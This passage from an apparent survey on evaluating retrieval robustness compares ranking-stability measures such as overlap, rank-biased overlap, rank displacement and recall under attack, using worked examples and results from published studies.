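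Grouping similar documents is risky because documents that look alike may disagree. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) pairs documents with lightly edited copies that support the opposite claim. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original above the copy in 83% of pairs. Two dense retrievers, from the Qwen3 and Jina families, did so in roughly half, which is about chance. If a retriever has so little basis for ordering two documents, a small query edit may well swap them. Top-1 retention is 0 whether the swap is between two copies of a news story, which is harmless, or between a medical guideline and its negation, which could be serious.

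Tied scores also cause the opposite problem. If two documents share the highest score for both the clean and the edited query, software that breaks ties by document ID will put the same one first each time, and retention will be 1. If it breaks ties at random, the first results will match only half the time, and with m tied documents the expected retention is 1/m, although the scores are just as stable. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) reports that breaking ties by ID inflates similarity scores between rankings.

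Ties are common when documents are short. *Repeatability Corner Cases in Document Ranking* (Lin and Yang, 2018) cites evaluations of tweet search in which many results had the same score and the rule for ordering them had a large effect on measured quality. *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026), a study of recommender systems, found that changing only the tie-breaking rule moved nDCG@10 by about 0.55 to 0.68 on data with many ties. A report of top-1 retention should therefore state how many queries had a tie for first place and how the software broke those ties.

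Top-1 retention also ignores how far a first result falls and how narrowly it stays first. A drop to rank 2 counts the same as a drop to rank 200, and a result that barely stays ahead counts the same as one with a wide score margin. Rank 1 is also usually the strictest cut-off. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran 190 video-search queries over about a million still frames and compared the results before and after several kinds of edit. For every kind, the share of results in common rose as the cut-off increased. Even punctuation changes, such as a full stop at the end of a query, altered the results. Frames from the same video can look nearly identical, so some of the differences in results may be swaps that no viewer would notice.

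## Overlap between the clean and edited result lists

A stability measure can compare the whole top k instead of only the first result. The simplest way is to count the documents that the two lists share. If Cₖ is the set of the first k documents for the clean query and Eₖ is the same set for the edited query, then

overlap@k = |Cₖ ∩ Eₖ| / k

In the example, edit 1 keeps A, B and D from the clean top five, and edit 2 keeps A, C and E. Overlap at 5 is therefore 0.6 for both, although edit 2 loses both relevant documents.

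Overlap at k also ignores order, so an edit that reversed the top five results would score 1. This suits a language model that receives all five documents together. Segal and Ambati (2026) argue in *JKO-RAG* that such a model works from a set of passages, not a ranked list. The measure is less suited to a person who reads from the top and stops early.

Jaccard similarity divides the same count by the number of different documents in the two lists combined:

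Jaccard@k = |Cₖ ∩ Eₖ| / |Cₖ ∪ Eₖ|

For both edits, the two top fives share three documents and contain seven different documents in total, so the Jaccard similarity at 5 is 3/7, or 0.429. When both lists have k documents, Jaccard equals o / (2 − o), where o is the overlap, the fraction of the k documents that the lists share. This formula converts one measure into the other for a single pair of lists, but not for published averages. If one query keeps all its results after an edit and another loses them all, mean overlap and mean Jaccard are both 0.5. If each query keeps half its results, mean overlap is still 0.5 but mean Jaccard is 0.333.

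### Cut-offs and average overlap

The choice of k can change the verdict on an edit. This table gives the overlap at each depth in the example.

| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Edit 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.833 | 1 |

Overlap at 1 is the same as top-1 retention. Edit 1 seems to change everything at a cut-off of 1 and nothing at a cut-off of 2. If software always passes five results to a language model, the cut-off k should be 5. No single cut-off is right when users read to different depths.

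Average overlap takes the mean of the overlaps at every depth from 1 to k:

average overlap@k = (1/k) × Σ overlap@d, for d = 1 to k

With k = 5, the overlap score is 0.603 for edit 1 and 0.653 for edit 2. Edit 2 scores higher even though it is the one that lost both relevant documents.

This happens because the score gives more weight to the top of the list. A document that ranks first in both lists counts at all five depths and adds 0.457 to the score, while one that enters the shared set only at depth 5 adds 0.04. Edit 2 leaves A in first place, and A alone provides 70% of its score. Edit 1 swaps A and B, so neither counts until depth 2. Extra weight at the top makes sense if readers look there first, but it gives a system the same credit for keeping its first result whether or not that result was good.

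### Rank-biased overlap

Average overlap still needs a cut-off. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) to compare lists that may be incomplete and may share only some of their members. RBO has no fixed cut-off. It averages the overlap at every depth, with weights that shrink by a constant factor p from each depth to the next:

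RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × overlap@d, for d = 1, 2, 3, …

The parameter p, which lies between 0 and 1, describes a reader who always looks at the first result and, after each result, either goes on to the next with probability p or stops. The chance of stopping at depth d is (1 − p) × p^(d−1), which is the weight in the formula. RBO is therefore the expected overlap between the two lists at the depth where the reader stops. The average stopping depth is 1/(1 − p), or 10 results when p is 0.9 and 100 when p is 0.99. As p approaches 0, the reader sees only the first result, and RBO becomes top-1 retention.

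The table compares RBO with the other measures. The RBO values assume that the clean and edited lists also contain the same documents below rank 10.

| Measure | Edit 1 | Edit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap@5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Jaccard@5 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| Average overlap@5 | 0.603 | 0.653 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.428 | 0.787 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.819 | 0.855 |
| RBO, p = 0.99 | 0.979 | 0.982 |

Edit 2 scores higher at every value of p. The gap nearly vanishes at p = 0.99 because reordering the first seven results has little effect on the score for a reader who goes 100 results deep.

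With a high p, RBO can also be low even when the first page is unchanged. Two lists with the same top ten documents in the same order and nothing in common below that have an RBO of 0.856 when p is 0.9 but only 0.275 when p is 0.99.

One way to choose p is to match it to a cut-off that people already use. In *Assessing top-k preferences*, Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020) used RBO to score search systems by how closely their results resembled an ideal list. They tried four or five values of p by hand for each k and chose the one that ordered the systems most nearly as nDCG@k did, which was 0.80 for k = 3, 0.85 for k = 5, 0.90 for k = 10 and 0.95 for k = 20. They were measuring accuracy, so these values are only a starting point for a stability test. Still, based on the value for k = 10, 0.99 is probably much too high for a system whose users see ten results.

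### Lists that stop early

The RBO formula runs to infinite depth, but real result lists end, so calculating it requires an assumption about what lies below the cut-off. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, by Matteo Corsi and Julián Urbano, describes three calculations that go back to Webber and colleagues. The minimum is the score if the lists share no further documents, and the maximum is the score if they share as many as possible. The third, which researchers usually report, is the score if the overlap at the last visible depth continues for ever.

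The table below shows the results for the example when the evaluator sees only the top five and p is 0.9. The first row is the result if a program stops the sum at depth 5.

| Treatment of ranks below 5 | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Two identical lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.238 | 0.275 | 0.410 |
| Minimum | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.672 |
| Overlap stays at its last value | 0.592 | 0.629 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.819 | 0.855 | 1 |

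The same two lists can score 0.238 or 0.819, and under the first two treatments even identical lists score well below 1. In this example the maximum happens to be the true value, because the missing documents reappear at ranks 6 and 7.

Longer lists reduce the uncertainty because the depths beyond n have a total weight of pⁿ, which drops below 1% after 44 results when p is 0.9 but only after 459 when p is 0.99. Short lists are common in practice, though. Campese and colleagues define RBO@5, which compares the top five results for an original query with the top five for each of ten rewrites by a language model and averages the scores over all test queries. Reproducing such a score requires knowing p and how ranks below the fifth were treated.

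### Ties

Tied scores are a further problem because RBO needs a definite order. Corsi and Urbano examined runs that research groups submitted between 2009 and 2014 to the Web Track, a yearly comparison of search systems. On average, 72% of the rankings contained ties, and a typical tied group had 12 or 13 documents.

They describe three ways to include ties in RBO. Suppose A and B tie for first place on the clean query, while the edited query puts B alone in first place. The overlap at depth 1 then depends on what the tie means:

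- If A and B really share first place, both count at depth 1. The overlap is twice the number of shared documents divided by the total size of the two sets, which is 2/3.
- If one of them is ahead but nobody knows which, the overlap is the average over both possible orders, which is 0.5.
- If the evaluator also corrects for the information that the tie has removed, the overlap is 0.707.

The second version gives the expected result when the software breaks ties at random, but it gives less than 1 when a list with ties is compared with itself. The third version always gives 1 in that case, so it seems the better choice for measuring stability, where an edit that changes no scores should count as no change.

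How RBO handles ties often makes little difference to the score. Corsi and Urbano compared three versions of RBO for tied rankings with ordinary RBO on 9,256 pairs of rankings that contained ties. The average gap was 0.02 or less at every p they tried, but about 4% of the comparisons differed by more than 0.1. The largest gaps mostly came from rankings in which nearly every document was tied or the ties were near the top.

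### Queries that people wrote

Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2017), in *Retrieval Consistency in the Presence of Query Variations*, used RBO to measure how much results depend on the searcher's choice of words. They tested five search systems on 100 topics from *UQV100*, their collection of queries written by 263 crowd workers. The experiment used 5,736 different queries, 19 to 101 per topic, and each system returned 200 results per query. Penha and colleagues later used the same collection for their taxonomy of edits.

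Each query had so many versions that no version was the obvious clean one, so the researchers built a reference list for each topic and system by merging the results of all the versions. A document earns (1 − p) × p^(i−1) points each time it appears at rank i, and the merged list orders documents by their total points. The system's consistency on a topic is the average RBO between this merged list and each version's list. The researchers set p to 0.9 in both steps and gave every distinct query the same weight, however many workers had typed it.

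The merged list is a sensible reference because it was usually better than the lists that went into it. Merging the results for all versions of each query, with p = 0.95, gave an average nDCG of 0.517 across the five systems, compared with 0.400 for the most popular version alone.

Consistency was low. About a quarter of the topics scored below 0.25, and only about 12% scored above 0.5. Topics with more query versions tended to have lower consistency, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between −0.35 and −0.43 for the five systems.

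Part of this instability may be appropriate. The researchers had corrected the workers' spelling, so the low scores reflect different wording, not typos. But Penha and colleagues found that many queries in this collection also differ in meaning, and a search system should return different documents for those. The study therefore measures how much a user's results depend on which query they think of, and it probably overstates how much results depend on wording that keeps the meaning.

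Comparing each list with a merged list also gives higher scores than comparing it with the clean list. Merging the three lists in the example with p = 0.9 gives the order A B C D F E G, followed by H, I and J. The average RBO between this list and the three originals is 0.891, while the average between the clean list and the two edited ones is 0.837. The merged list scores higher because each original list contributes to its order.

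### Video search and the brittleness index

Tran and Rossetto used both overlap at k and RBO in their study of 190 video-search queries. They tested seven versions of CLIP, a type of model that turns text and images into vectors in the same space, so that a written query can find a picture. They edited the queries in three ways: making small surface changes to typos, punctuation or capital letters; cutting a query down to its keywords or nouns, sometimes with the words shuffled; and using synonyms or paraphrases.

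Surface changes, such as adding a full stop, reduced overlap the least. Capitalization had no effect on most of the models because they convert all text to lower case. Synonyms and paraphrases left very little overlap. Shuffling the words reduced overlap less than cutting the query down to its nouns, which suggests that these models depend mainly on which words are present. However, cutting a query to its nouns can remove part of what the user asked for, so some of the lost overlap in that group is not the system's error.

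Tran and Rossetto define instability as 1 − RBO, with p set to 0.99. EVA02-L14 and FARE2-H14 were consistently more stable than the other models. EVA02-L14 uses a large language model to process the query, and FARE2-H14 was trained on queries with altered characters. However, EVA02-L14 was among the worst models on queries cut down to keywords.

A large change in the results is less surprising if the edit moved the query vector a long way. To allow for this, the researchers also calculated a brittleness index:

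brittleness = log(instability × D / m)

Here m is the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the vectors of the clean and edited queries. D is the average distance between pairs of different clean queries, and it adjusts for models whose vectors all lie close together. A high value means that the results changed a lot when the query vector moved only a little.

Suppose D is 0.5. A full stop moves the vector by 0.01 and gives an instability of 0.3, while a paraphrase moves it by 0.1 and gives an instability of 0.6. With natural logarithms, the brittleness is log 15 = 2.7 for the full stop and log 3 = 1.1 for the paraphrase. These numbers are invented, but the study found the same pattern. Paraphrases and keyword queries changed the results most, and brittleness was highest for punctuation and other surface edits.

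Some of that pattern may come from the formula. The limit on score changes given earlier, √(2 − 2c), equals √(2m), so it shrinks more slowly than m does. If instability is roughly proportional to the possible score change, an edit with a hundredth of the cosine distance produces a tenth of the instability and has ten times the brittleness ratio. Tiny edits would then look brittle in any model. Dividing by √m instead of m would remove this effect. Instability also cannot exceed 1, which limits the brittleness of large edits. If an edit doesn't move the vector, as with changes in capitalization in most of these models, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

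The index is safer for comparing models on the same kind of edit. It also helps engineers diagnose problems. When instability is high and brittleness is low, the text encoder is moving the query too far, and training it to place paraphrases closer together may help. When brittleness is high, many documents probably have nearly equal scores, so a small movement of the query is enough to reorder them.

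### Why published values are hard to compare

All three groups of researchers measured RBO, but they measured different things with it.

| Study | Reference list | Edited queries | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Merged from all versions of the query | People's own queries, with corrected spelling | About 10 on average (p = 0.9) |
| Tran and Rossetto | Results for the clean query | Automatic edits, from a full stop to a paraphrase | About 100 on average (p = 0.99) |
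| Campese and colleagues | Results for the clean query | Ten rewrites by a language model | First 5 results |

Two studies that agree on all of this may still use different formulas. The RBO formula that Tran and Rossetto print divides the number of shared documents at each depth by both the depth and the size of the union of the two lists. At p = 0.99, two identical lists would then score only about 0.047, so instability could never be lower than 0.953. Yet they report a baseline instability of 0.568, so their software must have computed something else, perhaps standard RBO or a version that uses Jaccard similarity at each depth. With p = 0.9, edit 1 scores 0.819 on standard RBO and 0.776 on the Jaccard version.

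Software adds to the confusion. According to the *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)* page in the documentation for PyTerrier, a toolkit for search experiments, the default p is 0.99, and a bug in an early release caused the user's choice of p to be ignored. Corsi and Urbano found a popular implementation whose changes for handling ties give wrong answers for lists without ties.

Overlap also tends to rise with k, partly by chance. Two random selections of k documents from a pool of N share a fraction k/N of their documents on average. This fraction is negligible in a collection of a million documents, but many systems rerank a small pool. With 100 candidates, a reranker that shuffled them at random for every query would have an average overlap of 0.1 at k = 10 and 0.5 at k = 50. The example has only ten documents, so the chance level at k = 5 is 0.5, and an overlap of 0.6 is barely better than random.

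Overlap also rose with k in Tran and Rossetto's collection of about a million images, and chance can't explain the increase. A more likely reason is that only results near the cut-off can leave the list after a small reshuffle. If an edit moves every result by at most five places, no more than five can drop out of the top k. Overlap is then at least 0.5 at k = 10 and at least 0.95 at k = 100, although the reshuffling is the same in both cases.

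An overlap score is useful mainly for comparing systems within one study. Reusing a published score requires knowing the formula, k or p, the reference list, the size of the candidate pool and the rule for ties. An average can also hide how the losses are spread across queries. A mean overlap of 0.6 could mean that every query lost two of its five results, or that 40% of queries lost all five and the rest lost none. The share of queries whose overlap falls below some threshold, which Bailey and colleagues report for topics, can separate these cases.

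### Comparing content instead of identity

All these measures treat documents as either identical or different, so replacing a document with a near-copy lowers the score as much as replacing it with an unrelated one. One solution is to measure how similar the documents in the two lists are.

Segal and Ambati compare the clean and edited lists using optimal transport, a method for finding the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. They represent each list as a set of weights on documents. Moving weight from one document to another adds a penalty of (1 − cos)² per unit of weight, where cos is the cosine similarity of the documents' vectors, so the penalty is close to zero for near-copies. The distance between the lists is the smallest total penalty for turning one into the other.

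In the example, edit 1 replaces C and E with F and G. Each document in a top five has a weight of 0.2. Suppose that C and F are near-copies with a similarity of 0.98, and that all other pairs have a similarity of 0.2. Moving the weight of C to F contributes 0.2 × 0.02² = 0.00008, and moving the weight of E to G contributes 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128. Almost all of the distance therefore comes from the replacement that changed the content, whereas overlap at 5 counts both replacements equally.

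Segal and Ambati used this distance to test a new reranker on simple edits, such as dropping a stopword or removing punctuation. They compared it with an otherwise identical version that ignored similarity between documents when adjusting the ranking. Across four datasets, the new reranker's results moved 22% to 38% less. But its ranking method explicitly penalises movement measured by the same kind of distance, so it had a built-in advantage on this test.

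A second experiment gave the opposite result when stability meant keeping exactly the same documents. On 25 queries, Segal and Ambati shifted the relevance scores directly and recorded the largest shift that left the same ten documents on top. The average was 0.88 for the version that ignored similarity and 0.29 for the new reranker. The new reranker tended to replace documents with similar ones, while the other kept the same ten under larger shifts but moved more weight between unrelated documents. Which is more stable depends on whether the user needs the same information or the same pages.

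Content measures miss differences that the embedding model does not capture. If a query edit replaces a result with a lightly altered copy that supports the opposite claim, the transport distance may be close to 0.

Relevance labels offer another way to treat different documents as equivalent. Houben's (2025) bachelor's thesis represents rankings both as document identities and as relevance values. A simple overlap measure using relevance values is the fraction of labels that the two top fives have in common. In the example, the clean top five has two relevant documents and three irrelevant ones. Edit 1 has the same mix, so its overlap is 1, while edit 2 has five irrelevant documents, so its overlap is 0.6. This measure separates the harmless edit from the harmful one, but it loses the main practical advantage of a stability measure, which is that it needs no labels.

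Which documents are returned can also matter when two lists are equally relevant. Bailey and colleagues give the example of someone looking for authoritative newspapers. One version of the query returns the Guardian, Die Zeit, the Financial Times and the Washington Post, and another returns the Wall Street Journal, Le Monde, the New York Times and the Globe and Mail. Someone who wants to return to a newspaper they found last week but has forgotten their exact query will find it with only one of these queries.

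## Rank displacement

Overlap at k records that a document has left the top k but not how far it went. Rank displacement measures the distance. If r(d) is the rank of document d for the clean query and r′(d) is its rank for the edited query, then

displacement of d = r′(d) − r(d)

A positive value means the edit pushed the document down. Edit 1 moves the relevant document B from rank 2 to rank 1, a displacement of −1. Edit 2 instead moves it to rank 6, a displacement of +4. Papers on attacks often reverse the sign, because their attackers want documents to rise.

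Signed values work for one document but not for a list, because rises and falls cancel. Over a full ranking, they always add up to 0. Over the clean top five, they average 0.8 for both edits. The list measure therefore ignores direction:

mean shift at k = (1/k) × Σ |r′(d) − r(d)|, over the clean top k

Documents A to E move by 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 places in edit 1, and by 0, 4, 1, 3 and 2 places in edit 2. The mean shift is 1.6 for edit 1 and 2.0 for edit 2, whereas overlap at 5 is 0.6 for both. Edit 2 is more harmful and has the larger mean shift, but this match is partly luck, because mean shift does not depend on which documents are relevant. If F and G were the relevant documents instead of B and D, edit 2 would improve the results and its mean shift would still be 2.0.

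### Documents that leave the visible list

The mean shift depends on each clean top-k document's rank after the edit, and some of those documents may no longer appear in the results. An evaluator who runs the retriever can find a missing document's rank by scoring it and counting the documents that score higher, but someone with access only to the returned results can't determine that rank.

Leaving missing documents out of the average is a bad solution. In the example, the three remaining documents move by three places in total under either edit, so both edits score 1.0 and the average doesn't reflect B's fall. An edit that kept the first result and replaced the other four would get a perfect score of 0.

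Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, gave missing documents an assumed rank instead. They started from Spearman's footrule, which adds up the absolute rank differences of all documents in two complete rankings. Their top-k version covers every document that appears in either list and places the missing ones at rank ℓ:

F = 2(k − z)ℓ + Σ |r − r′| − Σ r − Σ r′

Here z is the number of documents in both lists. The first sum covers those documents, the second covers documents only in the clean list, and the third covers documents only in the edited list. The formula gives 4ℓ + 3 − 8 − 9 = 4ℓ − 14 for edit 1 and 4ℓ + 3 − 6 − 9 = 4ℓ − 12 for edit 2.

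Fagin and colleagues call k + 1, rank 6 in the example, a natural choice for ℓ. The table shows how the choice of ℓ changes the mean shift and the footrule.

| Assumed rank of missing documents | Mean shift, edit 1 | Mean shift, edit 2 | Footrule, edit 1 | Footrule, edit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 10 | 12 |
| 6.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 12 | 14 |
| 101 | 39.4 | 39.8 | 390 | 392 |

Rank 6.5 reproduces the true totals because the missing documents are at ranks 6 and 7. In a large collection they may have fallen much further, so k + 1 gives the smallest shift consistent with what the evaluator can see. Using k + 1 also limits how much each document can contribute, so the document at rank 5 can lose only one place, however far it falls.

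A large ℓ causes a different problem. At ℓ = 101, the two edits score almost the same because the score depends mostly on how many documents went missing, which overlap already measures. Fagin and colleagues suggest that a list with the same documents in reverse order should score about halfway between an identical list and one with no documents in common. For k = 10, the reversed list scores 50. That is 45% of the score for a list with no documents in common when ℓ is 11 (110), but less than 3% when ℓ is 101.

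### Counting swapped pairs

The Kendall distance counts the pairs of documents that two rankings put in opposite orders. Fagin and colleagues adapted it to top-k lists with four rules, which edit 1 illustrates:

- Both lists contain A and B, in opposite orders, so the pair counts 1. It would count 0 if the order were the same.
- The clean list puts C ahead of D, but the edited list contains only D. D must therefore be ahead of C for the edited query, and the pair counts 1.
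- C appears only in the clean list and F only in the edited one, so their order must have changed, and the pair counts 1.
- C and E both appear in the clean list and neither appears in the edited one. Nobody can tell whether their order changed, so the pair counts p, a penalty between 0 and 1.

The total is 6 + 2p for edit 1 and 7 + 2p for edit 2. Setting p to 0 means assuming that the hidden pairs kept their order, while setting it to 0.5 means treating either order as equally likely.

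Fagin and colleagues compared the top 50 results of seven web search engines on 750 queries, using p = 0 and dividing by the largest possible distance. The average distance was 0.279 between AOL Search and MSN Search, which took some of their pages from the same supplier, and 0.938 between AltaVista and HotBot. On the same scale, edits 1 and 2 score 0.24 and 0.28, though with lists of only five results.

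For complete rankings, the footrule is always between one and two times the Kendall distance, but the two measures can differ on which edit is worse. Reversing the top five results gives a Kendall distance of 10 and a footrule of 12, while moving the first result down to rank 9 gives 8 and 16. The footrule penalises one long fall more heavily than a thorough reshuffle, while the Kendall distance does the reverse.

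The footrule with a fixed ℓ also satisfies the triangle inequality. If a typo moves the results by 4 and adding a synonym then moves them by 6, the two edits together move them by at most 10. The top-k Kendall distance can violate the inequality. For example, it is 1 between the top-two lists AB and AC and 2 between AC and CD, but at least 4 between AB and CD.

### Measures from attacks on documents

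Research on document attacks tracks one target document that the attacker wants to promote. Liu and colleagues list three common measures in their survey. The average boosted rank is the mean number of places that targets rise. The boosted top-k rate is the share of targets that reach the top k. The normalised ranking shift divides the rise by the starting rank.

The starting rank has a strong effect on these measures. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, used a language model to write sentences that would raise a passage's rank when inserted into it. They took 1,000 MS MARCO queries, each with 1,000 candidate passages, and attacked five passages from the middle of each ranking and five from the bottom. The table shows results for the best inserted sentence in each passage.

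| Starting rank | Average boost | Reached top 10 | Reached top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 100 | 59.2 | 62.2% | 93.1% |
| 996 to 1,000 | 781.1 | 29.1% | 49.4% |

The average boost is 13 times as large for the second group, although its passages were less than half as likely to reach the top 10. A passage at rank 60 can rise at most 59 places. Dividing the boost by the starting rank adjusts for that limit but hides the difference in how often passages reached the top 10. The average starting ranks were about 75 and 998, so passages in both groups rose by roughly 78% of their starting rank.

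The name "normalised ranking shift" also covers two different formulas. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (Wang, Lyu and Anand, 2022) divides the shift by the largest possible shift in a list of 100, but its printed formula uses 100 minus the starting rank, which is the largest possible fall. For a document that rises from rank 80 to rank 3, the printed formula gives 77/20, or 3.85. The largest possible rise is 79 places, so the value should be 77/79, or 0.97. If the example's ten documents are the whole list, B's fall from rank 2 to rank 6 is 50% under this formula and −200% under the survey's.

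These measures work for document attacks because only one document changes. If the system scores each document separately, the others keep their relative order and each moves by at most one place. A target that rises s places produces a Kendall distance of s and a footrule distance of 2s, so the size of its rise is enough to describe the whole change.

A query edit can change every score at once. In edit 2, F rises two places because B and D fall below it, but its rank alone cannot show whether the edit raised F's score or lowered theirs. One target's displacement is therefore weak evidence of how the rest of the list moved, so an evaluator needs to report displacement for both the target and the rest of the list.

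### Query attacks in image search

In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) measured how far an attacker can raise or lower an item's rank in searches with image queries. The attacker might be an advertising company that intercepts a shopper's photo and alters it slightly to promote or demote a product. The edit budget limits how much each pixel may change, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

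The reported measure is each target's normalised rank, which is its rank divided by the number of images. A randomly chosen target starts at 50% on average. Targets that the attacker wants to push down the ranking come from the top 1%, so they start at about 0.5% on average.

| Images | Largest pixel change | Promoting a random target | Burying a top target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 50% → 6.3% | 0.5% → 8.6% |
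| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.3 | 50% → 6.3% | 0.5% → 12.6% |
| Products sold on eBay | 0.06 | 50% → 1.1% | 0.5% → 73.8% |

Promotion was less successful than the percentages suggest. The clothing test set has 10,000 images, so 6.3% is about rank 630, which few shoppers would reach. Demoting a target moved it from about rank 50 to about rank 1,260.

The attacks in the table included a penalty for moving the five other images closest to the query. Without it, the attack on the digits promoted random targets to 0.2% and buried top ones at 94.1%. But the five images, which should have stayed near the top, moved to an average of 33.6% during promotion and 89.4% during burying. With the penalty, they stayed at 3.6% and 1.6%. A large displacement may therefore mean only that the edited picture no longer shows the same thing. For a text query, this would mean that the edit had changed the user's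 need.

Zhou and colleagues also trained models on altered pictures as a defence. On the eBay products, this lowered the burying attack's result from 73.8% to 51.4%, but it also lowered the share of unaltered queries with a correct first result from 63.1% to 46.4%. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) kept the normalised rank, introduced a new defence and averaged the results of nine attacks into one robustness score. One of these attacks tests whether the original first result stays in the top k. The average mixes rank changes with similarity and accuracy scores, so two models with the same robustness score may have different weaknesses. All these results come from small image networks and don't predict how current systems would respond.

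### Small moves at the top and large moves at the bottom

The mean shift gives a one-place move the same weight anywhere in the ranking. A move from rank 1 to rank 2 adds 1 to the sum, and so does a move from rank 901 to rank 902, which few users would notice. One remedy is to compare the base-2 logarithms of the ranks, so that the first move counts 1 and the second 0.0016.

Another remedy is to give each swap between neighbouring positions its own penalty, which can be higher near the top, as Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010) do in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*. A similar but simpler measure uses the change in a document's nDCG discount. The table shows several remedies applied to the clean top five.

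| Measure | Edit 1 | Edit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Median shift | 1 | 2 |
| Mean change in log₂ of rank | 0.780 | 0.743 |
| Mean change in nDCG discount | 0.201 | 0.123 |

The two top-weighted measures reverse the verdict, as RBO did, because edit 1 swaps the first two results.

Kumar and Vassilvitskii also allow documents to have weights, so that each swapped pair adds the product of its two weights to the distance. If B and D each have a weight of 3 and the other documents have 1, the Kendall distance over all ten documents is 10 for edit 1 and 21 for edit 2, compared with 6 and 7 without weights. Weighting separates the edits clearly, but it needs relevance labels, and the weight of 3 is arbitrary. It still counts B's rise past A as instability.

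### A few very large shifts

If nine of ten results keep their ranks and the last falls from rank 10 to rank 5,010, the mean shift is 500, although no document moved 500 ranks. The median shift is 0, but it would also be 0 if the last four results all disappeared.

The passages that Bigdeli and colleagues promoted from the bottom show the same problem in real data. Their average final rank was about 217, but nearly half of them reached the top 50, so the other half must have averaged rank 380 or worse.

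The share of documents that fall by at least a given number of places is easier to interpret. *One word at a time* (Raval, 2020) used this measure for attacks that changed a single word in a relevant passage, with three ranking models and two datasets. Replacing a random word with a similar one pushed 50% to 67% of passages down by at least one place, but no more than 2% by five or more. The strongest attack pushed every passage down by at least one place. On MS MARCO, it pushed 87% and 89% down by five or more places for two models, and 11% for the third. A threshold of five places therefore separated ordinary noise from serious damage much better than a threshold of one.

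With a threshold of three places, edit 1 in the example pushes down neither relevant document and edit 2 pushes down both. An evaluator without labels can apply the same threshold to the whole clean top k, but choosing the threshold is a matter of judgement.

### Collection size and near-ties

Displacement also depends on the size of the collection. If a collection grows tenfold with documents of the same kind, about ten times as many will score above any given document. With the same retriever and the same edit, a fall from rank 20 to rank 60 becomes a fall from about 200 to about 600. Normalised rank corrects for this but hides changes that users would notice. In a collection of a million documents, a fall from rank 1 to rank 100 changes normalised rank by only 0.01 percentage points. Raw displacements are comparable only between systems that search the same collection to the same depth.

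When documents have nearly equal scores, tiny score changes can move them many places in the ranking. If 50 documents have scores within 0.001 of one another and an edit shuffles them at random, they move about 17 places on average, even though the original score differences were too small to justify ranking one above another.

One remedy is to treat such documents as tied. *Partial rankings* (2018) describes a Kendall distance for ties that counts a pair as 1 if its order reverses and as p if it is tied in only one ranking. If all 50 documents form one tied group in both lists, the shuffle adds nothing to the distance.

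Documents with nearly equal scores are hard to group because a score can tie with two others that do not tie with each other. With a tolerance of 0.001, a score of 0.8000 ties with 0.8009, and 0.8009 ties with 0.8018, but 0.8000 does not tie with 0.8018. The evaluator has to choose where to separate the groups, and two documents with almost equal scores may end up in different ones. Weighting each swapped pair by the gap between its scores avoids this choice but requires access to the scores.

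## Recall at k under attack

Rank displacement treats every document alike, so a lost answer counts the same as a lost irrelevant page. Recall at k under attack counts only the relevant documents:

recall@k under attack = (relevant documents in the top k for the edited query) / (all relevant documents for the query)

Evaluators score each edited query with the clean query's relevance labels and average recall at k over the test queries. Unlike overlap or displacement, recall at k doesn't compare the edited query's results with the clean query's. An edited query has full recall if its top k results include every relevant document, even if the rest are new.

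### Drops and retention ratios

A score under attack means little without the clean score beside it. If s is the average score on clean queries and s′ the average on edited ones, researchers usually report one of these:

- **Absolute drop** = s − s′
- **Relative drop** = (s − s′) / s
- **Retention ratio** = s′ / s

The retention ratio is 1 minus the relative drop. Despite the name, it is unrelated to top-1 retention. The formulas also work for nDCG@10 or any other accuracy score. The table applies them to the example.

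| | Recall@5, edit 1 | Recall@5, edit 2 | nDCG@5, edit 1 | nDCG@5, edit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 1 | 1 | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| Edited score | 1 | 0 | 0.920 | 0 |
| Absolute drop | 0 | 1 | −0.269 | 0.651 |
| Relative drop | 0% | 100% | −41% | 100% |
| Retention ratio | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

A ratio above 1 means that the edit improved the results. For example, *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* reports a ratio of 1.05 for one retriever after synonym replacement.

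Papers use different sign conventions for the drop, so the sign of a published figure needs checking. Li and colleagues use the formula above, in which a loss is positive, but Liu and colleagues reverse the numerator in their "drop rate", (s′ − s) / s, so a loss is negative.

The retention ratio also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose edits raise one query's score from 0.1 to 0.2 and lower another's from 1 to 0.5. The average score falls from 0.55 to 0.35, a retention ratio of 0.64. But the ratios for the individual queries are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, as if the edits had helped. A query's ratio is also undefined when its clean score is 0. Dividing the average score after the edits by the average clean score avoids both problems.

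The gap between two retrievers can look larger in absolute drops than in relative ones. *Coverage Under Contradiction*, which edits documents rather than queries, includes a recall score for how much of a topic the top 20 results cover. The score fell by 0.145 for the keyword method BM25 and by about 0.18 for two dense retrievers. Because the dense retrievers started from higher scores, the relative drops were closer, at 21.4% for BM25 and 22.9% and 23.6% for the dense retrievers.

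### Robustness up to a tolerance

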